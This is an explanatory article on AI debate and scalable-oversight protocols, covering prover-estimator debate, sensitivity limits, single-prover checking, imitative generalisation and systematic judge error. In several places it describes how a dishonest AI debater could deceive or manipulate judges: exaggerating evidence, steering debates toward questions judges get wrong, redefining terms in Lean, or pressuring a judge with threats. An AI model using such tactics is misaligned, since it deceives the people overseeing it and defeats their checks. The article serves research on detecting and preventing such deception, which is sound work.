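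The size of the reward affects how long training takes. Suppose each claim has 60 subclaims and the debate has three rounds of splitting. An estimator that picked subclaims at random would need about 60³ = 216,000 debates to find one false leaf. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about 4³ = 64 debates. If all 60 subclaims have to be true, ρ is 60 and prover-estimator debate needs about as many debates as random picking.

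### What the estimator has to know

The estimator only needs to give estimates that the prover cannot tell from the truth, on average, over the questions they debate. The prover's guesses about which estimates are too high or too low are then no better than chance, even if the estimator does not know which subclaims are false.

To prove that such an estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one that gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever the prover has a test that can tell the estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to defeat that test. They show that after a limited number of adjustments, no such test is left. But each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure, and training would still have to find a suitable estimator.

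The size of this estimator, measured in basic operations and calls to the prover, is at most proportional to:

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

Here q is the number of subclaims per round, n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds, and η is the extra reward a dishonest prover might still get. Each additional subclaim makes the estimator about eight times as large. The factor 2^(3q) is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. For the 60 drug studies, it is about 10⁵⁴.

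Adding more evidence is a natural way to make an argument stable, but it also makes the estimator in the proof impossibly large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the number of subclaims per round stays fixed as questions get longer. The formula is only an upper limit, and some cases are much easier. For example, if exactly one subclaim is false and nobody knows which, the estimator only has to divide one by the number of subclaims.

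The estimator also has to know whatever the prover knows. In the example with four subclaims, suppose the prover knows which one is false but the estimator doesn't. The prover can pick that subclaim, say that the estimate of 3/4 is too high, and expose the flaw in its own argument. It gains 3/4 of a point, three times what an honest prover gained. An estimator with the same knowledge would give the false subclaim a probability of 0 and the others a probability of 1, leaving the prover nothing to gain.

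A commenter called Gurkenglas asked Brown-Cohen and Irving about this case. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar models, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's thoughts or context. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

### Right on average, against a known opponent

The guarantee covers a prover's average reward over many questions, so the prover may still do well on any one question with a wrong answer. With four subclaims and one unknown flaw, a prover that always says "too low" gains 1/4 of a point on three questions out of four and loses 3/4 of a point on the other. Its average reward is zero, which is fine for training. But anyone who used the score from a single debate to decide whether to believe the prover would accept a false claim three times out of four.

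The order in which the debaters choose their strategies also matters. The proof fixes the prover's strategy first and then builds an estimator to beat it, so it does not provide a single estimator that beats every prover. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds. In training, the estimator has to keep up as the prover changes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. A later protocol for the same class of problems, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes both limits.

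People decide the last round, so human error is a separate difficulty. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined judges who always consider negative-sounding claims improbable. The estimator could try to predict these biased verdicts, but they might contradict each other. The prover could then catch the estimator either disagreeing with the judge or being inconsistent. Irving answered that debate is a quick way to evaluate a large computation made up of human judgments, so if people are systematically wrong, carrying out the whole computation would not be safe either. Some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of bias, but Irving called this a big issue that needed more work.

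A debater can often make an argument more stable by backing each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide, but this can introduce errors if the evidence isn't really independent. If 40 favourable drug studies all rely on the same faulty data, for example, their agreement is only weak evidence that the drug works. The protocol doesn't check for independence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim could tell if they were independent.

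### Barnes's objection

In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the result should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on recursion. Barnes also thought the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", was a bit misleading. Irving agreed and added that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

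Jacob Pfau, who has worked on debate with Irving, questioned Barnes's view and suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Most people who had heard of the problem presumably did not know this, so the result should matter a great deal to them. Alternatively, Barnes might think the proof shows too little, because a small estimator could exist and still be useless in practice.

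Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. Barnes had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing this without also ignoring honest arguments that look the same.

The two positions are compatible. Pfau is right that the protocol removes the reward for obfuscation, which recursion alone did not do. It also improves on letting the challenger win, because an honest prover with a stable argument can now win however long the full argument is. But the honest arguments in the physics trials depended on many steps all being right, so their ρ would be large and the honest side would gain very little from them.

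Barnes also noted in the comments that the 2025 definition of stability excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but their ρ equals the number of steps at each level, so the protocol does no better than checking leaves at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in the proof checker Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on noisy evidence. This would not help with a long chain of physical reasoning that nobody can formalise.

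Barnes had two remaining reasons for hope, one of which was that the problem may be rare in practice. The method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for most claims, or the honest debaters in OpenAI's trials might have done better with separate lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

The other is a protocol for telling when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians can quickly check a lemma about the prime test, but not a claim that some interval contains no factors. If a debater could demonstrate this difference to the judge, the judge could trust the proof without checking every step. Barnes thought such a protocol would let judges trust some long and unstable arguments, though it would still miss anything a model has learned but can't support with an argument people can understand.

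## Rejecting arguments that a single error would overturn

Prover-estimator debate gives an honest prover very little reward when a conclusion depends on many subclaims that must all be true. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that rejects such arguments. If an argument is too sensitive to errors, the challenger shows this and wins at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds and without needing to know which one is false, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

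### How the protocol works

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of its subclaims are", and on a limit, ρ, on how sensitive an argument may be. The proposer answers the question, and then each round goes as follows.

1. The proposer breaks the current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. If the rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what the proposer said about the current claim, the proposer loses.
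2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the argument is. If the result is above ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the last subclaim. The proposer wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has completed a social science research project and defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the published literature supports it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the agent says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If the majority is really on the other side, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so the agent is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17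 in 66 chance of finding an error, or slightly better than one in four.

If the agent says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would reverse the majority, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. With a sensitivity limit of 4, the challenger does not have to look for the error, because the argument has a sensitivity of 50 and the agent loses for exceeding the limit.

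The challenger's task is much easier than the estimator's in prover-estimator debate, because the challenger does not have to judge how likely each paper is to be correct.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, comes from research on how many queries an algorithm has to make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it is the same quantity as the stability number ρ in prover-estimator debate.

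A block is a set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if the proposer's answers to all of them were wrong. An argument is sensitive if errors can be spread over many different blocks, so that no single subclaim is likely to be wrong. To measure this, give each block B a weight w_B. The weights of all the blocks that contain a particular subclaim may add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

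maximise Σ w_B over all blocks B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1

Suppose a bridge design is safe if the load calculation is right and at least two of three strength tests are sound. The proposer says all four subclaims are true. The load calculation is a block by itself, and so is each pair of tests. The load calculation can have weight 1. Each test belongs to two pairs, so each of the three pairs can have weight 1/2. The total is 2.5, and including larger blocks does not raise it.

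A problem of this kind, called a linear program, has a "dual", a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight t_i to each subclaim instead of each block:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1

For the bridge, the load calculation gets a weight of 1 and each test gets 1/2, which again adds up to 2.5. The challenger divides each weight by the total, which gives a 40% chance of picking the load calculation and a 20% chance of picking each test. If the design is unsafe, either the load calculation is wrong or at least two tests are unsound, so the challenger has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim. With equal odds for all four subclaims, the challenger would find a wrong load calculation only 25% of the time.

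The same reasoning works for any rule. If the proposer is wrong about a claim, the subclaims it answered wrongly form a block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. The dual gives this block a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. The challenger therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, however the proposer arranged its errors.

The calculation can be large, because q subclaims can form up to 2^q − 1 blocks. It is simple for the 99 papers because the majority rule treats them all the same. With an irregular rule, the debaters might have to keep the number of subclaims small.

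### The cost of catching a lie

When the challenger picks a wrong answer, the proposer has to defend it in the next round with another wrong answer. After d rounds, the judge therefore catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this bound is 1 in 64.

A lie will usually go undetected in a single debate, so the judge has to repeat the debate. The chance that a lie survives n debates is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 190 debates.

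The table gives the cost for different arguments, assuming every claim in the tree rests on 99 subclaims in the same way. The limits are rounded up to whole numbers.

| Argument at each level | Lowest limit ρ that admits it | Chance of catching a lie in three rounds | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers, majority decides | 4 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| 55 of 99 papers, majority decides | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
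| 50 of 99 papers, majority decides | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| 99 subclaims that must all hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If all 99 subclaims must hold at every level, the protocol does no better than checking leaves at random. With 66 favourable papers out of 99, the protocol needs about 190 human rulings, and the proposer answers at most 297 subclaims in each debate. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human ruling, but the proposer would have to write out the whole tree.

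### Guarantees for both sides

An honest proposer wins every debate, whatever the challenger does, if it has an argument within the limit at every level and knows the right answer to each subclaim. A proposer with a wrong answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, regardless of its strategy or computing power.

Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, theirs applies to each question separately, so a judge can repeat the debate to decide whether to believe a particular answer. They also expect training to be more stable, but their results are purely theoretical.

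Both guarantees treat human judgment as correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who sometimes makes mistakes when questioning a single AI system. They point out that each further check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected.

The same problem would affect repeated debates. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest proposer has an 85% chance of losing at least one debate in 190. The judge would therefore have to count losses instead of rejecting an answer after the first one. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false leaves, an honest proposer would lose about two debates in 190 and a liar could lose as few as five, so the judge would need many more debates to tell them apart reliably.

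### Why other protocols cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol of this type has a similar cost. They consider a checker that combines the judge with an honest challenger. It can see the whole tree and talk to the proposer as much as it likes, but can consult human judgment only m times. If each step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the proposer's answer is true or false, needs:

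m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

For ρ = 4, three rounds and 95% reliability, this is at least 58 consultations. The protocol uses 190 debates, about three times as many, and this ratio stays roughly the same for deeper trees. If 99 subclaims must all hold at each of three levels, every protocol needs at least 873,000 consultations.

A sensitive tree has many sets of leaves that would reverse the answer if human judgment on them were different, and a checker with few questions cannot cover them all. The proof shows that for at least one such set, the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of its leaves. When it asks about none of them, it sees the same evidence whether the answer is true or false, so it gives the same verdict.

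The bound includes the challenger's own predictions of human judgment, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the challenger has to search every step. It also assumes that every leaf is a different question, since otherwise one ruling could settle many leaves.

Li and colleagues also assume that human judgment is a black box, which the debaters can consult but not look inside. Some powerful results about interactive proofs depend on working with the program inside the box. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people, because it would amount to reading the code behind human judgment. They suggest that a better protocol might use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer. Their protocol does not use this ability, and an ordinary program could do the challenger's calculation and make the draw.

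### True arguments that lose

A proposer can have the correct answer, know that every subclaim is true, and still lose in the first round. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, an honest agent that says so loses under a limit of 4 because its argument is too sensitive to error. The protocol settles this kind of stalemate against the proposer without determining who is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same choice in prover-estimator debate. Zhang and colleagues also reject by default. In their protocol, the person rejects a claim if the rounds run out before it has passed enough checks.

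Sensitive arguments deserve distrust when people judge each step, because a single mistaken ruling can reverse the conclusion. A proposer can avoid losing by finding another argument for the same answer, since it needs only one within the limit. Developers can raise the limit to admit more arguments, but the number of debates then grows as ρ^d.

A proposer that has only a sensitive argument has an incentive to exaggerate. It loses every time if it admits that 50 papers support the assumption, but it can win about 98% of single three-round debates if it falsely says that 66 do. The soundness theorem does not rule this out, because the answer to the original question is still correct. Developers could reduce the incentive by letting the proposer withdraw, or by penalising a proven falsehood more heavily than an argument that is too sensitive.

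The agreed rule for combining subclaims can also exclude true arguments. The guarantee against liars holds only if correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct conclusion. Li and colleagues therefore require that people can easily verify this, and allow the rule to reject correct breakdowns that are hard to verify. A rule that is too permissive can let a bad argument pass the sensitivity test, as with the drug studies that shared faulty data.

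### Letting a proof checker handle the mathematics

A mathematical proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, because every step has to be right. But a computer can check whether each step is valid, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested Lean for mathematical subclaims. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can verify every step, so the sensitivity of a proof checked this way does not matter.

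AI systems have made this practical for difficult mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which algebraic expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently that had been open since 1979. Both proofs came with Lean versions, and three independently written checking programs accepted Anthropic's, as the Czech technology site Root.cz reported. Anthropic's paper has about 70 pages and its Lean version about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. If the Lean version contained a single mistake, a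 judge who read one line at random would be unlikely to find it.

The judge still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one the debaters were arguing about. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Lean does not establish this automatically. A dishonest debater could give a term a slightly different definition in Lean from its usual one, much as the dishonest debater in the iceberg trial switched between two meanings of "displacement". But the judge only has to compare the theorem and its definitions with the original claim, and can ignore the proof.

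A proof checker such as Lean can also make a mixed argument less sensitive. If 99 subclaims must all hold and Lean confirms 95 of them, only four can still be false, so the sensitivity falls from 99 to 4. If the same reduction is possible at each of three levels, the chance of catching a lie rises from about 1 in 970,000 to 1 in 64.

This works only for subclaims that the debaters can state formally. In the debate about the two pipes, Lean could confirm that a calculation follows from Bernoulli's principle, but not that the principle applies to real pipes with friction, where the honest debater suspected a mistake.

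### Checking one AI system without an opponent

If an ordinary program can play the challenger, a second AI system may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also object that debate relies on both systems having the right incentives and equal abilities, and on one of them being truthful. Their alternative uses a single AI system, the prover.

1. The prover carries out the whole task and records each question that calls for human judgment, together with the answer.
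2. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. It uses an existing cryptographic method to prove that a record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
4. The checker picks some entries at random, and a person answers the same questions. If any answer differs, the checker rejects the result.

The method requires the task to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A false result therefore requires more than that fraction to be wrong, so random checks are likely to find a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks. If ε is 5%, that is 40 checks, which miss a false result at most 13% of the time. Sixty checks would miss it less than 5% of the time. The number of checks is the same for a task with a thousand human judgments as for one with a million.

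Li and colleagues describe robustness as a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every answer has the same weight. If 17 of the 66 supposedly favourable papers are not favourable, a paper picked at random from all 99 has a 17% chance of being one of those 17, compared with 26% for a paper picked from the 66.

The difference grows with more levels. In the three-level tree, 17³ = 4,913 well-placed errors, or 0.5% of the leaves, could reverse the result. The single-prover method would need about 590 checks for a 95% chance of finding an error, and the prover would have to fill in all 970,299 leaves. The checker also needs a full description of the task in advance, whereas a debater can work out how to break down a claim during the debate.

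Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and no important result should depend on a few of their answers. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes but not necessarily against a dishonest prover. Suppose 99 steps must all be right and the prover records five people's answers for each. It can reverse the result by falsifying three of the five answers for one step, which is 0.6% of all 495 answers. With one answer per step, it would have to falsify 1% of the answers, so random checks are less likely to catch it when there are five. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

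They also give a method that needs only one check and works for fragile tasks if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at relatively few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose a false record. Any database can be converted into this form, but the random point usually does not correspond to a real question, so a person could not supply the answer.

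No single-prover method can verify every task with only a few checks, because when the result depends on every answer, the checker has to confirm them all. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids this by having the source of each answer sign it digitally. The prover then shows that it has a valid signature for every answer it used, so the task does not have to be robust and no opponent is needed. The source still has to give and sign every answer, which is reasonable for a laboratory instrument or a database. If the answers are human judgments, the method saves the checker's time but not the time of the people making the judgments.

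## Handling claims that rest on experience and not on argument

A debater can have a correct answer without having an argument for it. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that people broadly know things either by reasoning step by step, as in logic or calculation, or by learning patterns from data and applying them to new cases. Debate checks reasoning one step at a time, so a debater who learned an answer from data may be right but have no steps to show.

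The slinky question that Barnes and colleagues dropped was a mild case, because a judge who watched the videos would not have needed an explanation. The difficulty was even smaller in the honest argument about three icebergs. The writer expected to lose at one node because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available, and a better quotation might have fixed that.

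A physicist who senses that an approach will get messy has no video or quotation to offer as evidence. In an example Barnes gave Filan, one debater says it is better to analyse a physics problem in terms of energy than forces, because that worked better on past problems. The opponent says forces worked better. Both are reporting experience, and neither has a logical argument for the judge to examine.

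### What the judge can do with such a claim

The judge can ask for a track record. For example, the debaters could try both approaches on problems with known answers. This is slow when the difference is small. To tell an approach that works 70% of the time from one that works 60% of the time, the judge needs about 140 problems, even if the judge accepts a 5% chance of endorsing the worse approach and a 20% chance of missing the better one. A single debate may depend on dozens of such claims.

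An AI debater's track record is in its training data. Barnes explained to Filan how recursion would check that record. The debater states how well its rule of thumb did on each half of the data, the opponent disputes whichever figure is wrong, and the disputed half is split again. With a billion examples, about 30 splits would narrow the dispute to a single example. But the model has not kept these figures, so neither debater knows which half to dispute, and the debate runs into the same difficulty as an obfuscated argument.

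The judge can instead accept a probability from the debater. If the claims a debater called 80% likely have turned out true about 80% of the time, the judge has some reason to believe the next one. But this only works for claims someone eventually checks. A debater with a good record on those may still be badly wrong about claims nobody can check.

A stricter judge can reject the claim, so that nobody wins by appealing to experience. Barnes described a debate in which one copy of a model proposes a plan and another copy, the critic, warns that the plan would give the model a lot of power. The judge rejects the plan if the critic can support this warning, and otherwise accepts the plan if it looks good in other respects. A critic that recognises that a plan is dangerous only because it resembles other dangerous plans would therefore lose, and training would discourage it from making such warnings.

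Finally, in the discussion of Demski's essay, Shah suggested letting the judge say "I don't know" and either splitting the reward between the debaters or giving neither anything. If the reward is split, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning does better by forcing a draw, which is worth half a win.

If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, an honest debater may keep quiet about a real flaw. Demski's essay quotes an example from the researcher Vojtech Kovarik, in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The risk is worth taking if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if both debaters lose.

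### Learning from the data once

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, for many important decisions, people would need a way to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it by debate in each case. Christiano proposed a method for this called "learning the prior", later renamed imitative generalisation. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before looking at the data. Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), with photographs of dogs as the example.

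A developer has a set of photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky is standing on snow. The developer wants to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. The people available to help know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds. A neural network trained on the first set might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that it is any picture with many white pixels in the bottom half. Both rules fit the first set, but the white-pixel rule fails when huskies are on grass. Even people who had never heard of huskies would find that rule implausible, and imitative generalisation uses that judgement.

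1. A program searches for the best written instructions for labelling the photographs. Call a set of instructions z.
2. People judge how plausible z is before they see any labelled photographs. This gives its prior probability, P(z).
3. People who take z as correct say how likely each possible label is for each photograph in the first set.
4. The program looks for the z with the highest score:

   log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

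Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, and the sum covers the whole first set. People then use the winning instructions to label a sample of the second set, and a model learns to imitate them.

People could not make enough of these judgments themselves, so models learn to imitate them in steps 2 and 3 as well. The final model never has to generalize from snow to grass on its own, because its training examples come from the second set. People have already made that generalization, using instructions that they found plausible and that worked on the first set.

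Suppose people give the wolf-like description a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the white-pixel rule a prior of 1 in a million. If the two rules fit the photographs equally well, the description scores higher by log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. But white pixels are easier to recognise than a resemblance to a wolf. If people give the correct label a probability of 99% with the white-pixel rule and 95% with the description, the white-pixel rule gains about 0.06 bits per photograph and has the higher score after about 170 photographs. If they gave the correct label a probability of only 1% with the white-pixel rule for a single husky on grass, that photograph would cut the rule's score by about 6.6 bits relative to the description. The human prior therefore helps most when two rules fit the data about equally well. With enough data, a bad rule's slightly better fit can outweigh the prior.

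Barnes told Filan about a more serious version of this problem in ordinary machine learning. Training data contain mistakes. A model that describes the world honestly will be marked wrong on those examples, so training favours a model that predicts what the training process rewards. Nobody knows how such a model will behave on questions that people can't check.

### What this would add to debate

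In a debate, z could be a huge reference work containing everything a model could reasonably have learned from its data. The program would go through the data once, and debaters could then cite the result repeatedly. In the dispute about energy and forces, they would look up which approach works better for that type of problem. A debate could end either at a step of reasoning the judge can check or at a passage in z.

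Debate would also help people use z, which would be far too long for anyone to read. When the judge has to estimate how plausible z is, one debater could point to an unreasonable passage and the other could defend it.

The main difficulty is finding a form for z that people can understand and a program can search. Long texts are hard to search through, and some knowledge is difficult to put into words. Barnes thought it would be horribly inefficient to write out everything learned by AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and that people would not understand the result. A z could also score highly on the labelled data without explaining anything, by telling people to copy the output of a large neural network. People would then again have to trust the network on everything else.

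Barnes also considered making z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note identifying a neuron that detects dogs' ears. People could then see whether the part that recognises huskies depends on ears, fur and a tail or only on snow. They would tend to discover false notes, because anyone who relied on an "ear detector" that detected boats would label the dogs badly. But writing such notes for a large network is close to the hardest problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

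In a 2021 post, Barnes described the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. That April, Barnes told Filan that the researchers had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although Christiano was vaguely optimistic. Others kept discussing the idea, in the 2022 post *Learning the smooth prior* and in forum comments as late as June 2026. The underlying problem remains open. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider training models on tasks that people can supervise and relying on them to do well on tasks that people can't. They point out that developers would have to predict how the models will behave on the harder tasks, because they cannot measure it directly.

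### Questions without a definite answer

More data will not help if the question has no single right answer. Barnes and colleagues found this problem in several physics puzzles that had seemed promising. While inventing dishonest arguments, they noticed a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped to solve this by rewording the puzzles, but even a long explanation can leave some ambiguity.

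This was why Barnes and Christiano introduced the question-definer, who could read other examples from the same set to learn which simplifications the puzzles usually made. A debater could ask, for instance, whether to ignore air resistance, and both sides had to accept the answer. Barnes and Christiano wanted to avoid debates about definitions, which they considered mostly a side effect of their experiment.

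Outside an experiment, the person asking the question could play this role, but they may not have thought about what they need to know. Daniel Filan gave the example "Is Daniel an Australian?" He was born and raised in Australia and is a citizen, but lives in the United States. The correct answer is yes, but it would mislead someone trying to find out where he lives. Barnes added "Am I sitting still?", whose answer depends on what the motion is relative to.

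Asking which answer is better, instead of which is true, lets a debater explain such complications and win. But "better" can also mean better for the world. Barnes described a tactic from competitive policy debate in the United States, in which a team argues that the judges have a moral duty to vote for it. In one case, as Barnes remembered it, a team argued that its answer would make policy debate look more fun and that this would benefit students.

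Filan asked why the judge couldn't choose the answer closest to reality. Barnes replied that a debater could still persuade the judge that following this instruction would cause harm. The instruction would also help little with questions about what someone should do. Barnes and another AI safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, had thought of an extreme case in which a debater tells the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer. Barnes suggested having people monitor debates for suspicious persuasion, but said the team had not thought much about judges who stop following the rules.

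When a debate depends on values, it can at best end at something the judge cares about, and another judge may care about something else. Barnes was unsure whether people would even agree on how to improve a moral judgment. Many would say that more thought and information help, but others might say that people should keep their faith and avoid arguments that could tempt them away from it.

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post saw a similar problem in disputes between worldviews. Each side has assumptions that let it dismiss the other's objections, so the two will never agree that every step of a proof is valid. Someone replied that all arguments rest on unproven assumptions. If so, the judge's assumptions matter as much as the debaters', because they determine where an argument can stop.

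### When judges share the same mistake

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes debate as one of several methods that reduce hard problems to easier ones where people's judgment is reliable. If most people make the same mistake about the easier problem, asking more of them does not help. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks "fuzzy" when they have no clear criteria for success and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. They expect training to make the problem worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

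Some earlier experiments may have made human judges look more reliable than they will be in future. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed work that seemed to show that simple supervision methods were effective. The participants knew things that the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results. Recchia and colleagues note that people lose this advantage as models improve.

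*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to allow for mistakes by human judges. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on an ε fraction of questions.

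Suppose ε is 2% and Alice claims that a painting is a forgery. Her evidence comes from paint chemistry, brushwork style and past sales records, and each topic accounts for 1% of the questions. If any one topic is enough to prove the forgery, Bob can replace the answers on two of them and Alice still wins with the third. If she needs all three, Bob only has to replace the answers on one to defeat her claim.

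The size of Bob's set depends on which questions make up the total. Irving considers both the questions that people normally face and the questions that trained debaters put to them at the end of a debate. The two kinds could be very different. If people are wrong on 1% of normal questions, for example, debaters might learn to steer every debate into that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people are usually right about those questions.

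Bob's set would usually be too large to write down, so Irving proposed a solution that resembles cross-examination. Once the debaters have the question, the system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject the judge's answer to a particular question, and the system resets him after each reply. The system first asks him about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. During the debate, Bob may replace an answer only if Cliff rejects it, so he can't change his set to suit the debate. But Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid that.

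Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with people's judgments. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes use larger teams with more expertise and time to get more accurate answers, then compare ordinary judgments with those. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by whether the system still makes progress rather than by what is safe.

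Dai also doubted that many claims would survive Bob's objections. The questions relevant to a specialised claim are usually a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob can replace the answers to all of them. The forgery example avoids this problem only by making each topic unrealistically common. If questions about paintings made up less than 2% of all questions, Alice could never prove a forgery, however much evidence she had. Irving did not address this point in his reply.

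Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and many of these are close to random, but flattery and manipulation produce mistakes in a particular direction, which a debater can predict and exploit.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that existing debate methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as the drug studies that shared faulty data.

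### Debate without breaking claims down

Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that debate can work without requiring a correct answer to break down into steps. It starts from a conjecture by alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong that if an outcome is terrible by someone's values, there is always a way to explain to that person why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. The essay also assumes that bad arguments can be defeated, so a misleading defeater always has its own defeater. An answer can then be accepted because nobody has found a good objection to it, even if nobody has derived it. This could let a debater defend a claim that rests on experience.

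In Demski's example, someone finds $100 and asks two AI systems how to spend it. The first suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a home that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work until the money runs out. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second concedes. The judge has heard an objection and a convincing answer to it, but no proof that a kitten is the best possible use of $100.

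Under Demski's scoring, each system gains 1 point for its rebuttal and loses 2 when the other rebuts it, so both finish with −1. The second system would have finished with 0 if it had conceded at once. Demski wanted debaters to learn to concede when they have no honest objection. Since both debaters can then be honest, a developer with a reliable way of detecting lies inside a model could penalise every lie. Penalising every lie in an ordinary zero-sum debate might stall training, because one debater usually has to defend a wrong answer.

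Shah replied that Demski's assumptions might reintroduce decomposition. Standard debate requires only that a breakdown of the question exists that the debaters can find and the judge can check at every point, even if the judge could not produce it. Shah argued that a list of objections and replies could serve as such a breakdown. Demski answered that filtering out manipulative arguments does not show that every correct answer has a checkable argument, and Shah eventually agreed that the assumptions did not imply this.

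Shah's other, more damaging objection was that a liar may get away with a lie even if every lie has an honest rebuttal, because under Demski's scoring the rebuttal is worthwhile only if the liar has less than a 50% chance of finding a convincing reply. Demski agreed that this was a high bar, so the case depends on the hope that honest rebuttals are easier to find during training.

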